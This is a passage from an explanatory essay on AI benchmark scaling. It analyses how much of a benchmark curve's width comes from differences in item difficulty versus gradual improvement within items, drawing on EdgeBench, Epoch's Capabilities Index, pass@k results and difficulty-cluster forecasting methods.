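Growing reach and growing reliability, as defined, do not separately measure difficulty spread and item width. If a model's chance of solving a task in one run rises from 20% to 40%, its chance of solving it in at least two of five runs rises from 26% to 66%. Reach therefore increases even when every task improves gradually. On the lockstep benchmark, where all questions are equally hard, both reach and reliability would rise.

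McFadyen and colleagues also found that gains in reach were significantly concentrated on harder tasks on three of the six benchmarks. This result follows partly from their measure of difficulty, which is based on how often the same models solve each task. A task that nearly all models already solve counts as easy and has little room for further gains. Calculating a spread share would require each task's success rate for every model, along with the models' training compute.

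### EdgeBench's theory of aligned tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, proposes nearly the opposite explanation for a smooth average. The benchmark has 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games. Five leading models each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time, and the researchers tracked the best score so far.

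Progress on single tasks was jagged, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The average over all tasks closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is elapsed time, S_max the ceiling, t_mid the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β the steepness. This is a logistic curve on a logarithmic time axis. It explained on average 99.8% of the variation in the five models' average curves (R² = 0.998), and the fit improved as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

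Their theory treats a task as a network of small units of score, in which each unit an agent earns makes others easier to earn. Progress is then proportional to the share already earned times the share remaining, which produces a logistic curve. The theory assumes that the tasks' midpoints and speeds become nearly identical when averaged over many tasks, so that the whole benchmark follows one logistic curve. In the variance split, this means a spread share near zero.

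The logistic curve had a typical error of 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.398 for a cumulative normal curve. Tasks that are each solved suddenly would also produce a cumulative normal curve if their thresholds were normally distributed, so the good fit does not show that the midpoints are close together. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two curves and prefers the logistic because of the mechanism the paper proposes.

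To support that mechanism, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of the six shorter runs scored 36.1. An agent's earlier work on a task therefore helps it make later progress. But this would be equally true if the tasks' midpoints were widely scattered.

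The theory's own equations suggest a better test. If x is a task's score as a fraction of its ceiling and X is the average of x over tasks, then

average of x(1 − x) = X(1 − X) − variance of x.

When X is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25 minus the variance. The variance is zero if every task is half finished, and 0.25 if half the tasks are finished and the rest are untouched. The individual task scores would then show how closely the tasks progress together.

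The average scores still set an upper limit on both terms of the split. For Claude Opus 4.8, a curve with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and β = 0.97 matches the six published scores between 2 and 12 hours to within 0.3 points. The curve's standard deviation is about 0.8 decades of time, so neither the difficulty spread nor the root-mean-square item width can exceed that.

Part of the item width comes from how the benchmark defines a task. Each task gives partial credit, and an agent may earn different parts hours apart. In one task, an agent reconstructed the analysis of a gravitational-wave signal, and its score had five components. Between hours 4 and 5, the component for the source's motion rose from 64.2 to 89.0. That component counted for 30% of the total, so its rise accounts for the increase in the task's score from 52.3 to 59.7. If each component were a separate item,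 some of the task's width would become spread in difficulty between items.

Plotting scores against time instead of tokens makes little difference if an agent uses tokens at a steady rate, because multiplying time by a constant only shifts a curve along a log axis. The rate is not steady when the agent has to wait for grading or for an interrupted service. GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours, so its curve partly reflects the reliability of the service.

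### From inference to training compute

The fixed width of 0.557 decades does not apply to training compute, because it comes from making independent attempts with an unchanged model. The spread share can apply under certain conditions, and a pattern found by Brown and colleagues suggests that those conditions hold. When they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, the curves for models from the same family had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. The curves would differ in this way if a larger model multiplied the success rate on every hard question by the same factor.

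Suppose each question's p grows in proportion to training compute raised to a power g, which is the same for all questions. Then, for a fixed, large number of attempts, the curve of pass@k against training compute has an item width of 0.557/g decades and a difficulty spread equal to the standard deviation of log₁₀ p divided by g. Since g cancels out of the spread share, a benchmark with a 76% share when plotted against attempts also has a 76% share when plotted against training compute.

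When a benchmark counts a single attempt, as most do, the spread share depends on how p approaches 100%. With the same questions, the share is 84% if p keeps growing at the same rate until it reaches 100%, and 62% if the log odds of success grow steadily, so that p levels off gradually.

Success rates do not seem to rise by the same factor on every task from one model generation to the next. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which tasks new models will become able to solve. Bayesian fits to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations, but distinguishing two models is easier than predicting which tasks the next one will solve.

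The narrow curves of long runs do not carry over either, because they describe how much one model's token use varies between successful runs on a task. A model may use about 5 million tokens whenever it succeeds, even if the success rate on that task took several generations of models to rise from 10% to 90%.

The conversion between training and inference compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI considers the data behind the estimate thin. If Ord's ratio held for every task, all widths would double and the spread share would stay the same, but the share could change if the ratio differed between tasks.

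The assumption that success rates grow by a common factor can be tested with existing data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Large Language Monkeys* page provides the individual results that Brown and colleagues released, covering 525 items and 13 models. They tested eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same MATH problems. If the assumption holds, plotting each problem's log p against log model size should give roughly parallel lines, at least for problems that the models rarely solve.

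## Using the split to read and forecast benchmark scores

Most benchmark results are published only as averages, without the answers to individual questions. Epoch AI combines such averages into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places many models and benchmarks on one scale. The index also gives each benchmark a slope, but this slope does not necessarily measure how much the questions differ in difficulty.

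### Slopes in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using compute or release dates, and then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their scores rise at different rates because their slopes differ. WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A logistic curve with slope α rises from 20% to 80% over 2.77/α index points, which is 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

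In the paper behind the index, Ho and colleagues attribute the slope to the spread in task difficulty, although item width also affects it. In a shorter summary for general readers, they describe the slope more safely as how quickly the benchmark saturates.

The variance of each benchmark's curve is π²/(3α²), which gives a standard deviation of 22.7 index points for WeirdML and 8.6 for ARC-AGI. Neither the difficulty spread nor the root-mean-square item width can exceed these values. If the item width is 8 points on both benchmarks, the difficulty spread is 21.2 points for WeirdML (88% of the variance) and 3.3 points for ARC-AGI (14%). WeirdML's difficulty spread is then 6.5 times as large as ARC-AGI's, although its curve is only 2.6 times as wide.

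Item widths could also differ between the two benchmarks. WeirdML scores a model's programs by their accuracy, so the score on a single task can rise gradually, whereas a model either solves an ARC-AGI puzzle or fails it. Gradual improvement within tasks may therefore explain part of WeirdML's shallow slope.

Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks do not publish results for individual questions, and they recommend a question-level version as future work. In an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI built a combined mathematics index from results on individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition. Such data could show the split for those benchmarks.

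Slope estimates for new benchmarks warrant extra caution. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. Epoch AI's current method also estimates the typical variation in slopes from all benchmarks together, so when a benchmark has few informative scores, its estimated width depends partly on the other benchmarks.

### From index points to years

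In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest index score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best model's expected score takes 2.5 years to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. At 6 points a year, the same rise would take almost six years on WeirdML and just over two years on ARC-AGI.

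The division works because the slopes and the pace use the same index points. Ho and colleagues' paper uses a different unit, in which the frontier advances by 0.55 a year. Dividing WeirdML's 35 points by 0.55 would mix the two units and wrongly give 63 years. In the paper's unit, GPT-5 is 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap defined as 20 points on the index. One unit is therefore about 24 index points, and the paper's pace is about 13 index points a year, close to the later estimate.

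Epoch AI's list of record-setting models provides a check. On ARC-AGI, the fitted curve passes 20% at an index of 138.8 and 80% at 152.0. OpenAI's o1 passed the first value in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the second 11 months later, in November 2025. On WeirdML, going from 20% to 80% took about two years, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This is shorter than 2.5 years because the record index rose by about 13 points in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These dates are based on expected scores, and a model's actual score on one benchmark can differ.

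Converting index points to compute is less certain. In three Llama model families, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose on average by 0.168 of their units for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. That is about 9 index points per decade (tenfold increase) of compute, so WeirdML's 35 points correspond to 3.8 decades. Estimates for the individual families range from 3.2 to 5.3 decades, and these Llama models are much weaker than current models.

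With training compute growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, an increase of 3.8 orders of magnitude would take more than five years. Frontier models covered that range in about two years because methods improved as well. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Scores on a benchmark can therefore rise quickly even if its items span a wide range of compute.

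### Choosing questions to set the width

A test maker can widen a curve by adding easier and harder questions. Merging two equally large tests, each with ARC-AGI's slope but with average difficulties 30 points apart, raises the variance from 75 to 300 squared points. The standard deviation doubles to 17.3 points, so the combined score takes about twice as long to rise from near zero to near its maximum, even though the questions are the same and the models improve at the same rate.

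Keeping only equally difficult questions narrows a benchmark's curve to its item width. On WeirdML, this would cut the standard deviation from 22.7 points to 8 if the item width were 8, but only to 20 if it were 20.

Anyone with question-level results can test how much of the width of a benchmark's curve comes from differences in difficulty. They can use half of the models to sort the questions into groups of similar difficulty, then fit a curve to each group using the other models' results. If these curves are much steeper than the curve for the whole benchmark, differences in difficulty caused most of the whole curve's width. The groups are also useful for forecasting.

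### Forecasts by difficulty group

OpenAI used difficulty groups to forecast GPT-4's results on the programming problems in HumanEval. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

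OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined if any success rate is zero. The method therefore worked only for problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts.

Hu and colleagues tested two HumanEval problems with very large numbers of attempts, and their results show why grouping helps. As model size grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, success on the easier problem rose from 36% to 80%, and on the harder one from 0.06% to 0.8%. The average of the two rose by 22 percentage points, of which the harder problem contributed less than half a point, even though its success rate grew thirteenfold. Once models always solve the easier problem, all further gains must come from the harder one, and the earlier averages contain almost no information about it.

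### Clustering by difficulty

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* turns this idea into a full forecasting method. The ByteDance researchers trained nine models, from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, with the same architecture and data mixture. They used the eight smaller models to forecast the benchmark scores of the largest, which was trained with about 27 times as much compute as the next largest.

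The researchers first sampled 100 answers to every question from each small model. To reduce noise, they did the same with the checkpoints just before and after each one and averaged the results. This gave them a list of success rates for each question, ordered by model size. They set aside questions that every small model failed on all attempts, because they could not tell from the data when a larger model would solve them.

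Next, a clustering algorithm grouped questions with similar lists, and therefore similar thresholds and steepness. The algorithm limits how far a question may be from the centre of its cluster and breaks up clusters of fewer than ten questions. It then tries again to group the leftover questions and stops when no assignment changes.

For each cluster, the researchers fitted the curve

y(C) = g + (1 − g) exp(−aC^(−b) − c),

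where C is now training compute, g is the guessing rate, a and b set the position and steepness, and c lowers the ceiling. They discarded clusters whose scores barely grew or whose fitted ceilings were very low. The remaining questions made up 94% of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of BBH.

The researchers extended each remaining curve to the 70-billion-parameter model's compute and averaged the predictions, weighting each cluster by its number of questions. Finally, they converted the predicted score on these questions into a score on the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve fitted to the results of the small models and of Qwen2-72B, an existing model from another developer.

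Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by 1.55 percentage points on average and by 2.68 at worst. A single curve fitted to each benchmark's average missed by 3.10 points on average. Forecasts that first predicted the training loss missed by 5.29, partly because smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same loss, contrary to what Du and colleagues had found.

Part of the accuracy came from including Qwen2-72B, whose scores were already close to the target model's (56.9% against 57.3% on MMLU-Pro, for example). Without Qwen2-72B, the average error was 2.65 points, only slightly lower than the single curve's. A developer forecasting a model stronger than any existing one has no model with similar scores to include.

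The researchers also tried forecasting two other targets. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11. For the 70-billion-parameter model after further training on high-quality data, the average error was 2.18 points. The researchers warn that the method works less well for targets of around 10 billion parameters, because the smaller models used to forecast them fail too many questions.

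### The formula for averaging within a cluster

The theory behind the fitted curve contains a slip, which does not affect the forecasts. If L is a model's loss on the whole answer to a question, its chance of giving that answer is exp(−L). Let the losses on a group of questions have mean μ and variance σ². Around the mean,

exp(−L) ≈ exp(−μ) [1 − (L − μ) + (L − μ)²/2].

The middle term averages to zero and the squared term to σ²/2, so

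average success ≈ exp(−μ) + exp(−μ)σ²/2.

The paper's last term, σ²/(2μ), is wrong. The proof starts from a correct rule for averaging success rates, but then uses the mean and variance of the losses instead of those of the success rates. With μ = 3 and σ² = 1, the correct approximation gives a success rate of 7.5%, while the printed one gives 21.6%. The error doesn't affect the fitted curve, which omits this term. The argument for tight clusters also still holds, because the term is zero when all questions in a cluster have the same loss.

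The split could also be estimated from the cluster fits, though the paper does not do this. Once rescaled for its floor and ceiling, each curve has a standard deviation of 0.557/b decades and a mean position of (log₁₀ a + 0.25)/b. The difficulty spread can be estimated by the variance of these means across clusters, with each cluster weighted in proportion to its number of questions and the height of its rise. This would probably understate the spread, because the method discards the questions that no small model can solve.

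### Forecasts of whole benchmarks

Averages are often easier to forecast than their parts. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores over a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks, each a set of questions. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average whether the tasks improve suddenly or gradually, so the split can't be inferred from this difference in error.

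Later work improved forecasts by comparing models by ability instead of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families. A single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores, and within each family it rose linearly with log compute. Using a few such factors, they accurately predicted several supposedly sudden abilities from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. Performance on these tasks followed a smooth S-curve, which can also result from averaging over questions that each switch abruptly from wrong to right.

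*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law relates training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) stresses that models with similar training compute differ widely in reasoning and instruction following. It therefore asks what score a developer can reach with high probability after post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Because of this variation, a forecast for one developer's next model can be much more precise than one for an arbitrary model with the same compute.

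The split affects what a forecast implies for single tasks. If the spread share is high, a rise from 50% to 75% means that models begin to reliably solve about another quarter of the questions, but if it is low, they become somewhat more reliable on nearly every question.

### From width to speed

A mathematics test might have four kinds of question: arithmetic, algebra, competition problems and research problems. If models master them one after another, going from solving 10% to 90% of each kind within one decade (a tenfold increase) of compute, the average score rises over about four decades. If the curves also have similar shapes, differences between the kinds account for about 1 − (1/4)², or 94%, of the variance.

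If compute grows by 0.7 decades (about fivefold) a year, the score on the whole test takes almost six years to rise, and the score on each kind of question takes about 17 months. If methods also become six times more efficient every year, these times fall to under three years and about eight months. Someone who judges the speed of progress by the average score will expect each kind of question to take several times longer than it does.

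The same mistake is easy to make when comparing AI with people. Suppose that beginners average 20% and specialists 80% on a varied test with WeirdML's slope. At 14 index points a year, AI takes 2.5 years to go from the beginners' score to the specialists'. But if success on a single task rises from 20% to 80% over 5 index points, that rise takes about four months.

The wide human range may also come from the mixture of tasks. Beginners could average 20% by always solving the easiest fifth of the test and failing the rest. To find out how long AI takes to go from beginner to specialist level on one task, a researcher has to measure beginners and specialists on that task and record when AI reached each group's success rate.

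Even if AI progresses quickly on each task, a job that requires all the tasks on the test can't be fully automated until AI can do the hardest one. The full spread of difficulty therefore still affects how long an employer must wait to automate the whole job.

### When single questions improve slowly

The easier HumanEval problem that Hu and colleagues followed has a wide item curve. Success rose from 0.4% with 0.03 billion parameters to 80% with 1.5 billion, a fiftyfold increase in model size. If training data grew in proportion, compute rose by about 3.4 orders of magnitude, which would take almost five years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

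If most tasks on a benchmark behave like this, success on a single task rises about as slowly as the benchmark average, and AI takes years to go from a beginner's success rate on a given task to a specialist's. With WeirdML's slope and an item width of 20 index points, the spread share is only 22%. Success on a typical task then takes about 2.2 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 2.5 years for the benchmark.

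Repeated attempts also help more on such a benchmark. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it will solve about 94% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but if it always solves the same half, the extra attempts add nothing.

### An estimate from two attempts

Readers can roughly estimate the spread share if a developer publishes both the ordinary score and pass@2, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in two attempts. The estimate assumes the normal-ogive model, in which an attempt succeeds when log compute exceeds the question's threshold plus a random error. Two attempts at the same question have the same threshold but independent errors, so the correlation between their sums of threshold and error is the variance of the thresholds divided by the total variance. This ratio is the spread share ρ.

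For a model that scores 50%, a standard result for two correlated normal quantities gives

pass@2 = 3/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

| Spread share | Score with one attempt | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the true spread share is 90%, an error of two percentage points in pass@2 would move the estimate to about 84% or 95%, depending on the error's direction. Bias is a bigger problem, because any strengths and weaknesses specific to one model affect both of its attempts equally and look like differences in difficulty. A low sampling temperature also makes the two attempts more alike. Both effects make the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. A low estimate is therefore stronger evidence that accuracy on single questions rises gradually than a high estimate is that it rises abruptly.
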